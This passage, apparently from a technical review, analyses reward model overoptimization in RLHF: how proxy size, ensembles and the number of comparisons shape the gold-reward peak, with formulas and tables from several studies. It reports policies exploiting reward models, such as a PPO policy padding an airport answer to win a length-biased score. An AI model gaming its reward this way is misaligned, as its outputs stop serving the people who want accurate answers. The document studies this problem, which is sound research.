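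A year before this result, a reader commenting on Gao and colleagues' forum post about their paper asked whether ten 10-million-parameter reward models would beat a single 100-million-parameter one. Gao guessed that the ten would do a lot worse if trained in the naive way, on different splits or shufflings of the data, because ensembling doesn't seem to work very well. He added that he had run few such experiments and was not very confident. Coste and colleagues trained their ensembles in roughly this way, and the ensembles clearly helped. But their win rates compare each ensemble with single models the same size as its members, so they don't show whether several small models can replace a large one with the same total number of parameters.

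Coste and colleagues argue that ensembles take fewer resources, because a larger reward model needs a larger pretrained language model, whereas an ensemble only needs several fine-tuned copies of an existing one. This argument is good for someone who would have to pretrain the larger model, but weaker for someone who can download one, as Coste and colleagues did. Most of the remaining computation then goes to running the reward models, and five copies need about five times as much as one. Ahmed and colleagues reduced that computation by giving a single model three output layers and taking the lowest of the three scores. This reached about the same gold reward as using three separate models.

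### What else changes with size

All of these experiments changed more than the number of parameters. Every proxy began as a pretrained language model, and a larger pretrained model has usually learned more about language and the world before it is trained on any comparisons. It can recognize factual errors or missed instructions that a smaller model cannot, so it only has to learn from the 90,000 comparisons how much they matter. Pretraining compute also increases, by roughly a thousandfold for a thousandfold increase in parameters if all the models in a family are trained on the same amount of text.

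The measured trend therefore shows what happens when a developer replaces a small pretrained model with a larger one from the same family, but it does not show that the extra parameters cause the improvement. To separate the effect of size from that of pretraining, researchers could train reward models of one size from checkpoints saved at different stages of pretraining, or compare sizes after equal pretraining computation. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Coste and colleagues did this. The trend also may not hold across families, since a recent small model can have better features than an older large one.

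Better features would explain why $\beta$ falls. A reward model that cannot judge an answer's content has to rely on something simpler, such as length, which is easy to push to extremes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) offers some indirect support. It studies methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, so the model that grows is the policy. It finds that smaller models extrapolate more strongly on simple features such as length, and that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences stand in for the gold reward.

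Coste and colleagues give an example of a policy exploiting length. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO against a single 44-million-parameter reward model correctly named Seattle-Tacoma, then repeated throughout a long paragraph that the airport was a major hub for several airlines. The researchers saw this in other PPO answers too and concluded that the reward model favored long answers regardless of content.

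Parameter counts can be misleading for very small models. Removing the output layer cut the smallest Pythia model from 14 million to 7 million parameters. The input table that converts words into vectors is about as large as the removed layer, so it accounts for nearly all of the remaining 7 million parameters. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, this table is only a small part of the total. The two reward models therefore differ in capacity by much more than their parameter counts suggest, and a trend line based on parameter count may be distorted at the lower end.

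### Slow optimization can look like robustness

Coste and colleagues found that the policy improved more slowly during PPO against the larger, 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, so they ran those experiments for 6,000 steps instead of the usual 3,000. The difference between single reward models and ensembles became clearer in the later steps, as the policy diverged further from its starting point.

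Comparing reward models after equal numbers of steps could have been badly misleading. Suppose two reward models have the same gold-reward curve, with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, but after 3,000 steps the policy trained against the first has moved a distance of 15 and the policy trained against the second has moved 7.5. The first policy is well past its peak, with a gold reward of 0.88, while the second is almost at its peak, with a gold reward of 1.48. Someone looking only at these scores would conclude that the second reward model was more robust, although it would fail in the same way after about twice as many steps.

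The error can also make the larger reward model look worse than it is. If both runs end before their peaks, its slower run has the lower gold reward. Plotting gold reward against KL divergence, as both studies did for their main curves, avoids the problem as long as the curves extend past their peaks. Coste and colleagues' summary of performance by size instead shows the gold reward at the end of each run. Doubling the steps for the largest model makes that comparison fairer but does not guarantee that the runs ended at comparable points on their curves.

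In best-of-n sampling, the number of samples, n, determines the KL distance from the initial policy in the same way for every reward model. This makes trends with reward model size easier to interpret than in PPO. However, experiments that cap n miss the peak in true reward more often for large reward models than for small ones.

### Proxies that approach the gold model in size

The choice of gold model may also exaggerate the benefit of size, because the experiment cannot detect errors that the proxy shares with the gold model. The largest proxy in the original sweep had half as many parameters as the gold model and the same architecture, so it probably shared more errors with the gold model than the smaller proxies did.

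In the ICML version of their paper, Gao and colleagues added a warning that the synthetic method can only give a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. Some of the fall in $\beta$ between 3 million and 3 billion parameters could therefore come from the proxy becoming more similar to the gold model, without a matching gain in accuracy about what people want.

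This objection applies less to the open-model replication. Its largest proxy had less than a fifth as many parameters as the gold model, which came from a separate project, and larger proxies still led to better gold rewards. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues also used several proxy sizes, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, but mainly to check a law about the amount of data. To measure how much of the size trend remains without a gold model, researchers would need people to judge the responses that reward models of different sizes select at the same n.

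## More comparisons for the same model, and the minimum that helps

Developers who cannot use a larger reward model can collect more comparisons for the one they have. To measure how much this helps, Gao and colleagues trained 12-million-parameter proxy reward models on datasets of different sizes and optimized against each one with both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, they also tried every combination of reward model size and dataset size.

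More comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, and Coste and colleagues later found the same with open models. But the improvement was much less regular than the improvement from larger reward models, and there was hardly any until the dataset reached about 2,000 comparisons.

### Why the coefficients follow no clean law

Gao and colleagues found that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed roughly logarithmically with the size of the reward model, but followed no comparably simple pattern as the amount of data changed. They plotted both best-of-n coefficients against dataset size without proposing a formula for either.

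Part of the difficulty probably comes from the smallest datasets. A reward model that has learned nothing ranks responses at random, so best-of-n returns a random response and the gold reward stays at zero for every n. This makes the fitted curve flat, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both near zero. Once the model starts to learn, $\alpha$ must rise, and $\beta$ must also rise for the curve to turn down. $\beta$ can fall only after that, as the reward model becomes more reliable, and a single logarithmic trend can't describe this rise and fall.

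The published plots also average each coefficient over all reward model sizes, which makes them a poor guide to the peak. Suppose one model has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, and another has $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.4$. The heights of their best-of-n peaks, given by $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$, are 1.25 and 0.16, which average 0.70, but the averaged coefficients give a peak of only 0.47. Aouad and colleagues later avoided both problems by fitting the height of the peak directly to the number of comparisons.

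### The threshold near 2,000 comparisons

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size had a validation loss close to 0.693, the loss from random guessing. Best-of-n with 1,000 samples also barely improved the gold reward.

The loss alone could mislead because it depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order. A reward model that put the better response ahead in every pair, but only by 0.014 points, would have a loss of 0.686, which is close to chance, even though its ranking was perfect. A lightly trained reward model could plausibly have a milder version of this problem if a few updates had taught it something about the order but had not yet spread its scores apart. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the poor gold rewards indicate that the rankings themselves were poor.

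Above the threshold, reward models of every size improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. But the larger models did not need substantially less data to cross the threshold. This is surprising, because their better pretrained features should let them learn from fewer examples. Gao and colleagues say in a footnote that the result contradicts some of their other internal findings, which they do not describe, and may be an artefact of this setup. The claim that the threshold is about the same at every size is therefore less secure than the claim that these models had a threshold.

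### Four passes over the same comparisons

A small dataset also means few parameter updates, so the reward models might have trained too briefly. Gao and colleagues checked this by training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times, which takes as many updates as one pass over 8,000. They chose these two sizes because the sharp improvement falls between them, and averaged the gold rewards over reward models of different sizes.

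| Training | Validation loss | Reduction from guessing | Highest accuracy if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 | 0.007 | 56% |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 | 0.009 | 57% |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 | 0.038 | 64% |

The accuracies in the last column follow from the losses. If a calibrated reward model gives its preferred response a probability of $1/2+\varepsilon$, it is right that often, and its expected loss is

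$$-\left(\tfrac12+\varepsilon\right)\log\left(\tfrac12+\varepsilon\right)-\left(\tfrac12-\varepsilon\right)\log\left(\tfrac12-\varepsilon\right)\approx \ln 2-2\varepsilon^2.$$

Solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the accuracy. A model that is more confident about some pairs than others is less accurate at the same loss, so these accuracies are upper limits.

Three extra passes over the old comparisons lowered the loss by 0.002 and left the gold reward unchanged. The same number of updates on 6,000 new comparisons lowered the loss by 0.031 and raised the gold reward substantially. Too few updates therefore cannot explain the failure at 2,000 comparisons.

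### A threshold or a slow start

The losses are compatible with a threshold below which reward models learn nothing, but also with gradual improvement. The reduction in loss is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, so a small advantage over guessing barely lowers the loss. In the table, $\varepsilon$ grows from about 6 percentage points at 2,000 comparisons to about 14 at 8,000. That is a factor of 2.3 for four times the data, close to the factor of 2 we would expect if $\varepsilon$ grew with the square root of the amount of data.

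A simple model of learning produces this kind of growth. Suppose each response has $d$ independent features of equal variance, and true reward depends on one direction in the space of features. The learner estimates that direction by averaging the differences in features between the better and worse response of each pair. The part of each difference that lies along the true direction always has the same sign, so it survives the averaging. The other parts are random and shrink in proportion to $\sqrt{d/M}$ after $M$ comparisons. While $M$ is well below $d$, the correlation between the learned reward and the true one is therefore approximately

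$$\rho \approx c\sqrt{\frac{M}{d}},$$

where $c$ is about 0.8 when every label is correct. For small correlations, the advantage over guessing is about $\rho/\pi$, so it grows with the square root of $M$ too.

If the reward models had followed this rule below 2,000 comparisons, training on 500 would have given an advantage of up to 3 points and lowered the loss by only about 0.002, which would look like no progress on most plots.

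Gold reward is a better test because it grows with the correlation rather than its square. An advantage of 3 points corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. If rewards are normally distributed, picking the best of 1,000 responses using a score with that correlation would raise the gold reward by about 0.3 standard deviations. That gain would probably be visible, yet Gao and colleagues describe very little improvement below 2,000 comparisons. This is evidence for a real threshold, or at least a steeper start than the simple model predicts. The evidence is limited because 3 points is an upper estimate from two measured losses.

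The simple model also suggests that the threshold number of comparisons is higher if a reward model's pretrained features contain many distractions, and lower if quality already stands out among them. Larger models have more features, but they may also represent quality more clearly. If these effects roughly cancelled in the GPT-3 models, reward models of different sizes would have similar thresholds.

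### Learning from forum votes first

If a reward model lacks distinct comparisons, developers can look for some that people have already made. Askell, Bai and colleagues tried this at Anthropic in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), a year before Gao and colleagues' study. They added a stage called preference model pretraining between ordinary language-model pretraining and training on the target comparisons. They took the comparisons for this stage from public websites.

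| Source | Text that counts as better | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | The answer with the higher score, based on votes and on whether the asker accepted it | 5.8 million |
| Reddit | The comment with more upvotes | 1.1 million |
| Wikipedia | The section after an editor undid suspected vandalism | 1.4 million |

The researchers then trained the models, which ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on small samples from seven target datasets. These datasets covered summaries, likely continuations of a text, and five kinds of ethical judgment. With 500 target pairs, pretraining on a mixture of all three sources raised average accuracy substantially for models above about a billion parameters, but did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 target pairs, the large models still benefited, but by less.

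Preference pretraining thus reduces the need for new labels mainly when the reward model is large, since small models apparently cannot apply what forum voters liked to a different task. Most of the range of sizes that Gao and colleagues tested lies below the point where pretraining began to help. This dependence on size also makes it less likely that the minimum amount of data that helps is generally the same for all model sizes.

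In the simplest version of the method, the researchers trained the model only on which text was better. The extra stage then helped when there were very few target pairs, but eventually did worse than skipping it. It helped consistently once they also trained the model to reproduce the better text word by word. They suspect that a model trained only on preference labels picks up trivial features, such as length or how often certain words occur, and that learning to write the text forces it to use more substantial ones.

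The form of the labels also mattered. Teaching the model to tag answer A "good" and answer B "bad", rather than to rank A above B, raised average accuracy by about 5 percentage points with 500 target pairs and 2 points with 5,000. The researchers reasoned that a detailed ranking learned from a forum often conflicts with the ranking in the target task, so the model first has to unlearn it.

They tested this explanation on an artificial task with 676 symbols in an arbitrary order. Each model first learned a scrambled version of the order and then trained on the correct one. The more scrambled the first version was, the more examples the model needed afterwards, and beyond a certain point it did worse than a model with no pretraining. Forum votes can therefore reduce the number of labels needed only to the extent that voters and the people who label the target data want similar things.

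Askell and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out data but did not optimize a policy against these models. They expected reinforcement learning to improve roughly in line with preference accuracy, but their experiments do not show how far the gold-reward peak would move. Only the summarization dataset closely resembles the comparisons that developers usually collect to train a policy.

Anthropic soon made the extra stage routine. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes reward models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, all of which had preference pretraining on the same three sites before training on human feedback. WorldPM later built on the same idea with millions of forum comparisons. Many developers now get a similar benefit without a separate stage by starting from a published chat model already trained on people's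 preferences.

### How newer reward models learn from a few hundred comparisons

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, published learning curves for a reward model of this kind. They trained it from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters, on MultiPref, a dataset in which people compared pairs of answers. Each training label came from one randomly chosen annotator. The smallest runs used a tenth of the training data, about 580 comparisons after removing ties.

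The table gives average scores over 30 runs with ordinary Bradley–Terry training and three passes over the data. RewardBench is a public collection of test comparisons, and RewardBench 2 is its harder successor.

| Comparisons (approx.) | Held-out MultiPref pairs | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 71.0% | 65.2% | 33.2% |
| 1,200 | 71.9% | 69.1% | 37.7% |
| 2,900 | 71.2% | 74.6% | 46.2% |
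| 5,800 | 70.9% | 78.4% | 52.6% |

With less than a third of the comparisons in Gao and colleagues' threshold, this reward model picked the better response in 71% of held-out pairs, well above chance. That is also higher than the 64% that the earlier calculation allows for the GPT-3 reward models after 8,000 comparisons. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different tasks, and because Kaufmann and colleagues tested on majority votes and left out ties, which removes some of the hardest pairs.

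How much data seems to be enough depends heavily on the column. Accuracy on held-out MultiPref pairs did not improve between 580 and 5,800 comparisons. This was partly due to overfitting, since with two passes instead of three, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.2%. The RewardBench scores kept rising, by 13 points on the original version and 19 on its successor. The standard deviation of RewardBench results between runs fell from 5.1 points at 580 comparisons to 2.3 at 5,800.

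RewardBench contains prompts and answers from outside the training set, so it tests how well the reward model handles unfamiliar text. Gao and colleagues expect failures on such text to account for most of $\beta$. With a few hundred comparisons, a reward model may therefore beat chance on familiar prompts but still be easy to overoptimize. This is an inference, because Kaufmann and colleagues did not optimize a language model against their reward models.

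*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) shows the same difference between familiar and unfamiliar data. It trained an OPT-based reward model on 5,000 summary comparisons and tested it on Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. The model chose correctly in only 61.9% of pairs, despite training on well over 2,000 comparisons. The paper concludes that a reward model can need far more data when the test comparisons differ from the training ones.

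In Kaufmann and colleagues' experiments with 580 comparisons, a third pass raised the RewardBench score from 61.9% to 65.2%, while doubling the data to about 1,200 comparisons and keeping two passes raised it to 64.9%. RewardBench 2 shows the same pattern, so on unfamiliar prompts a third pass helped about as much as doubling the data. On held-out MultiPref pairs, only the new data helped. With their settings, one pass over 580 comparisons takes at most ten updates, so these small runs may have stopped too early to use everything in the data. Gao and colleagues found no such limit in their control at 2,000 comparisons, but that result clearly does not hold for every model and test.

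Kaufmann and colleagues also tested whether more informative labels could replace some comparisons. Their method uses agreement among annotators to teach the reward model how strong each preference is. With about 30% fewer comparisons, it matched the ordinary method's final score on RewardBench 2. With 580 comparisons, however, it scored 30.0%, below the ordinary method's 33.2%, so it did not reduce the minimum number of comparisons that helps. Measuring agreement also took four annotations per pair, so the method did not reduce the number of human judgments needed.

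A reward model can start learning from even less data when its features fit the task well. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024) reports over 90% accuracy from about 100 comparisons. Its reward model used a pretrained encoder to judge an agent's behavior from visual input. This result shows that preference learning has no general minimum near 2,000 comparisons, but it is weak evidence of how many text needs, because telling two courses of action apart may be much easier than judging two written answers.

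### Runs of 600 comparisons with measured gold reward

Accuracy only indirectly indicates how a reward model performs under optimization. Aouad and colleagues measured gold reward directly, in runs starting at 600 comparisons. They trained their proxies from Qwen3 base models, which had not been trained as chat assistants.

The smallest run is an extreme case. Each update used 600 comparisons from two prompts, so this run consisted of a single update on only two prompts. The researchers added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. A dataset of 4,800 comparisons covered 16 prompts, and the largest, with 300,000, covered 1,000. A developer who collected 600 comparisons on 600 different prompts would have a much more varied dataset.

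They published the gold-reward curve for 600 comparisons only as a plot, but their fits provide some evidence about a threshold. They fitted the peak gold reward of ten runs with a smooth function of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The runs were evenly spaced on that logarithmic scale, so the lowest three should lie near 600, 1,100 and 2,000 comparisons. If gold reward had stayed flat across these three and then risen exactly as the function predicts, the fit would have explained about 96% of the variation between runs.

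When labels always favored the response with the higher gold score, the reported fits explained 97 to 99% of the variation. They show no sign of a flat stretch up to 2,000 comparisons, especially for the two smaller proxies, whose fits reached 99%. With noisy labels, the fits explained about 95 to 96%, so a flat start is still possible. Aouad and colleagues suggest that noisy labels require more comparisons before the errors average out and the expected growth becomes clear.

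### What determines the minimum

Noisy labels should raise the threshold. In the simple model of learning, flipping a fraction $q$ of the labels at random multiplies the useful part of the average by $1-2q$ and leaves the random part about the same, so reaching the same correlation takes $1/(1-2q)^2$ times as many comparisons. Flipping a quarter of the labels, as Coste and colleagues did, multiplies the requirement by four. Real annotators disagree mostly about close pairs, which carry less information, so their errors should raise the requirement by less.

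Gao and colleagues' GPT-3 models would therefore probably have needed more than 2,000 comparisons from human annotators. Yet the 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model did well on familiar prompts with about 580 labels from individual people. The pretrained model itself seems to matter more here than label noise.

The figure of 2,000 is best understood as specific to the models, prompts and training settings that Gao and colleagues used in 2022. The newer results do not show which change lowered the minimum, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is larger than any of the original proxies, was trained on different text, and had already been trained as an assistant. Researchers could separate these causes by taking one model before and after its preference training, training both versions on between 250 and 4,000 comparisons from the same gold model, and measuring gold reward under best-of-n.

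Until then, a developer with a recent chat model can reasonably expect several hundred comparisons to produce a reward model that beats chance on prompts like those in the training data. RewardBench scores were still rising at 5,800 comparisons, so a policy optimized hard against a reward model trained on only several hundred could soon produce responses that the reward model scores inaccurately.

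## A proposed law for how the peak grows with the number of comparisons

Once a dataset is large enough to help, a developer needs to know how much the next batch of comparisons will add. Gao and colleagues' measurements give no simple answer, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ follow no clean trend as the data grows. In their preprint of September 2026, Aouad and colleagues set the two coefficients aside and asked how high the gold-reward peak can rise. Their answer is that the attainable gain grows roughly in proportion to

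$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget, the largest divergence in nats that the policy may reach. The smaller term sets the limit, so more data stops helping when $K$ is small, and more optimization stops helping when $M$ is small. They prove this for a simplified selection problem and then test the dependence on $M$ with real reward models.

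### A selection problem with independent rewards

The simplified problem starts with a large collection of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset of at most $M$ comparisons shows which response in each compared pair is better. Each response then enters an "admissible set" with probability $p$, regardless of its reward. The policy takes the comparisons and the admissible set as input and picks one response from the set.

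Without the admissible set, the developer could find one excellent response and always return it. Because nobody knows in advance which responses will be available, the developer has to use the comparisons to rank many of them. This loosely resembles answering different prompts, since an excellent answer to one is useless for another.

The optimized policy's divergence is measured from a base policy that doesn't depend on the rewards. The base policy can depend on which pairs the dataset compares, but not on which responses won. Its average reward is therefore $\mu$, and the gain is the optimized policy's average reward minus $\mu$. The proxy reward for each response is its expected gold reward given the comparisons.

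### Two limits on the gain

The KL budget gives the first limit. Under the base policy, the choice of response is independent of the rewards, so the reward $R$ of the chosen response behaves like a random draw. For any function $f$, a standard inequality limits how much its average can grow when a distribution $Q$ changes to $P$:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f] \le \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) + \log \mathbb{E}_Q[e^f].$$

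Setting $f = t(R-\mu)$ for a positive number $t$ and choosing the best $t$ gives the limit met earlier, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. Since rewards are independent, the data gives no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than the best admissible response in the data, or $\mu$ if every such response is below average.

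Call that best possible gain $Z$. On average, at most $2pM$ compared responses are admissible. Bounding the exponential of a maximum by the sum of the exponentials gives

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}] \le 1 + 2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms and again choosing the best $t$ gives a limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. Together, the two arguments show that

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

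The second argument does not depend on the labels, so it would hold even if the dataset listed the exact reward of every response in it. Better labels therefore could not remove the logarithm, which comes from how slowly the maximum of a normal sample grows with sample size.

### A dataset that comes close

To show that a policy can achieve gains of this order, Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset from $m = \lfloor\sqrt{2M}\rfloor$ responses. They compare every pair, which requires at most $M$ comparisons and, with clean labels, ranks all $m$ responses.

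The base policy picks uniformly among the ranked responses that are admissible. The optimized policy draws $s$ of these at random and returns the best, much as best-of-n does. Its KL divergence from the base policy is at most $\log s$ nats, so $s$ can be as large as $e^K$ if enough responses are admissible. The gain is the expected maximum of $s$ normal draws, about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log s}$ for large $s$.

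The next table compares this construction with the limit when every response is admissible and $K$ is large enough not to matter.

| Comparisons | Responses ranked | Gain from the construction | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 34 | 2.1σ | 3.8σ |
| 300,000 | 774 | 3.2σ | 5.2σ |

Both columns grow like $\sqrt{\log M}$, and for very large datasets they differ by a factor of $\sqrt2$. Much of the gap arises because every pair is compared. If earlier answers could guide the choice of the next pair, as in a sorting algorithm, 300,000 clean comparisons could rank about 20,000 responses, for a gain of about 4.0σ. Aouad and colleagues leave this kind of adaptive collection to future work.

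For noisy labels, they rank responses by the share of comparisons each one wins, and prove growth of the same order. But the proof gives only a weak guarantee for datasets of realistic size. If noise reverses about a third of the labels, the proof's bound on the reward lost to ranking mistakes falls to one standard deviation only at around $10^{39}$ comparisons. For smaller datasets, the proof guarantees only what a policy can gain by following a single label. The real loss must be far smaller than the bound, since each of 774 responses would take part in 773 comparisons. Still, the evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ growth with noisy labels comes mainly from the experiment.

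### Setting the KL budget from the amount of data

The formula implies that the budget $K$ should grow in proportion to $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Each tenfold increase in the dataset should therefore add the same number of nats to the budget. A larger budget cannot raise the limit, and a smaller one leaves some of the data unused.

The theorem does not determine exactly how fast the useful budget grows with the amount of data. Its upper limit on the budget is about $\log(2pM)$, which rises by 2.3 nats with each tenfold increase in data. In the construction, the budget is $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$, which rises by only 1.15 nats. For best-of-n, the divergence is roughly $\log n - 1$, so the number of samples should grow in proportion to $M$ under the upper limit and to $\sqrt M$ in the construction.

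A different theory gives a useful check because it does allow gold reward to fall. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume that true rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and that the proxy has root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ on the base policy's responses. They compare best-of-n with a good reference policy and show that, up to a constant, it falls short by at most

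$$\frac{R_{\max}\,C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

The coverage coefficient $C$ is larger when the base policy rarely produces the responses that the reference policy often produces. As $n$ increases, the first term shrinks because a good response is more likely to appear, while the second grows because the samples include more responses that the proxy badly overrates. Huang and colleagues prove that this growing loss occurs in some cases.

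The two terms balance when $n$ is about $(R_{\max}C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, ignoring the logarithm. If the proxy's squared error falls as $1/M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, as in many standard estimation problems, then $\varepsilon$ falls as $1/\sqrt M$ and the best $n$ grows as $M^{1/3}$. The KL budget again grows as $\log M$, but with a smaller coefficient.

| Basis for the rule | Best n grows like | Nats to add when M goes from 600 to 300,000 |
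|---|---|---|
| Aouad and colleagues, upper limit | $M$ | 6.2 |
| Aouad and colleagues, construction | $M^{1/2}$ | 3.1 |
| Huang and colleagues, with errors shrinking as above | $M^{1/3}$ | 2.1 |

The agreement on $\log M$ doesn't hold if no response is much more likely under the reference policy than under the base policy. In that case, the best $n$ in Huang and colleagues' analysis grows only like $\log M$, so the budget should barely change as $M$ grows.

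None of these theories gives a usable value for $K$, because $p$ and $C$ are unknown for a real language model. A developer could measure the best $K$ at one dataset size and add one or two nats for each tenfold increase in data. This increment may differ for PPO, which uses far more nats than best-of-n to reach its peak. But if the best $K$ is proportional to $\log M$, and divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, then the best number of steps rises by only about 40% when the amount of data grows 500-fold.

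The rule also doesn't account for where the comparisons come from. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) distinguishes two benefits of preference data. The data improves the reward model's fit to its training distribution, and it can reduce the mismatch between that distribution and the optimized policy's responses. The paper derives no rule based on the number of labels. A thousand comparisons between responses from an already optimized policy may justify a larger KL budget than a thousand from the initial policy.

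### Why the theorem has no peak

In Aouad and colleagues' model, the proved gain levels off as the KL budget grows and never declines. This is because each proxy score is the expected gold reward given the data, so the proxy is right on average about any response the policy selects. The proxy scores a response missing from the data as average, which is also what the base policy earns.

A decline requires a proxy that makes worse mistakes, or an initial policy that is already much better than an arbitrary response. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a related problem with the second feature. In its simplest version, each outcome is independently safe or unsafe, only a random subset is attainable, and the initial policy is safe more often than a randomly chosen outcome. An agent that fully optimizes a proxy containing little information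 ends up with something close to a random attainable outcome, which is worse than where it started. But under mild conditions, some proxy containing very little information still improves on the initial policy if optimization is weak enough, so performance rises and then falls as optimization increases.

Preventing that fall without limiting optimization takes much more data. Let a fraction $q$ of outcomes be safe, and let each be attainable with probability $p$. For a fully optimized policy to be safe with probability $v$, Marklund and colleagues show that the proxy needs at least

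$$\frac1p\left[v\log_2\frac vq + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\right]$$

bits of information about the true reward. With $q = 1\%$, $v = 50\%$ and $p = 1/1{,}000$, this is about 2,300 bits. A comparison's label carries at most one bit, so the developer needs at least 2,300 comparisons. If $p$ is one in a million, the minimum rises to 2.3 million. These values are invented, but they show how a dataset can be large enough to make moderate optimization worthwhile and still be far too small to make unlimited optimization safe.

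### Measuring the peak from 600 to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues took their prompts from LMArena, a website where people vote on chatbot responses, but did not use the votes. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open chat model, wrote the responses, and a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled 300 pairs for each of 1,000 prompts. The Qwen3 proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

To measure the peaks, the researchers generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They traced the best-of-n curve up to n = 8,192, about 8.0 nats, and recorded its highest average gold reward. They then fitted $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ to ten such peaks, for values of $M$ between 600 and 300,000.

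They repeated this with exponential tilting, which weights each of the 8,192 responses in proportion to $e^{\lambda \hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is the response's proxy reward and $\lambda$ controls the strength of optimization. This is the optimal solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, computed here on a fixed pool of responses. For the noisy runs, they drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of the labels.

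The table shows the share of variation between peaks that the fitted curve explained, or $R^2$.

| Proxy size | Labels | Best-of-n | Exponential tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Clean | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | Clean | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | Clean | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The two columns are not independent evidence, because both methods use the same proxies and response pools. Also, as $\lambda$ grows, tilting converges on the top-scoring response out of 8,192, which best-of-n also returns at its largest n.

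If the law holds, data has strongly diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. A further hundredfold increase, to 30 million, raises it only to 4.15. This increase would add about 59% as much gold reward as the whole range of the experiment did, for 100 times the labelling cost. Because the fit includes a free intercept $a$, a 40% rise in $\sqrt{\log M}$ does not imply a 40% rise in gold reward. The experiment therefore tests the shape of the growth but not whether the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$.

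### How well the data identifies the curve

The measurements rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with clean labels and best-of-n, these fits reach an $R^2$ of only 0.571 and 0.803, respectively. Plain $\log M$ is much harder to reject, because it reaches 0.990 in the same setting, compared with 0.992 for the proposed law, $\sqrt{\log M}$. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fits slightly better. The researchers' statistical tests found no significant difference between the two for this proxy, but favored $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies with clean labels.

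The two fits were almost certain to be this close, because even if ten peaks followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ exactly over this range, a straight line in $\log M$ would explain 99.8% of their variation. Telling the two curves apart would take measurements with less scatter than these, or a much wider range of $M$.

Curves with very different futures can also fit well. The simple model of learning from the previous section, in which a learner averages the features of better and worse responses, gives a correlation between proxy and gold reward of

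$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{M}{M+h}},$$

where $h$ depends on the number of features. At any fixed n, the best-of-n gain is proportional to $\rho$ when rewards are normal. It grows like $\sqrt M$ at first and then approaches a ceiling. If the ten peaks had followed this curve with $h = 20{,}000$, a fit of $\sqrt{\log M}$ would still have reached an $R^2$ of 0.986.

| Assumed curve | Gain from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons, relative to the gain from 600 to 300,000 |
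|---|---|
| $\log M$ | 74% |
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 59% |
| $\sqrt{M/(M+20{,}000)}$ | 4% |

For a developer with 300,000 comparisons, collecting 30 million could be a reasonable investment or almost a complete waste, depending on which curve is correct. The experiment gives some reason to prefer the first two curves for the smallest proxy, but the margin is small for such a large extrapolation.

### What changed with the size of the proxy

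Aouad and colleagues tested whether the law holds for larger proxies, and published the peak heights only as plots. Their $R^2$ values give some information about the shape of the growth, but not about whether a larger proxy peaked higher, because $R^2$ stays the same if every peak doubles.

The next table shows how well each function fits the peaks measured for tilting with clean labels and two invented sets of peaks. One invented set follows the law exactly, and the other follows the saturating curve with $h = 10{,}000$. Each column gives the $R^2$ for one fitted function.

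| Peaks | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly on the proposed law | 1 | 0.998 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
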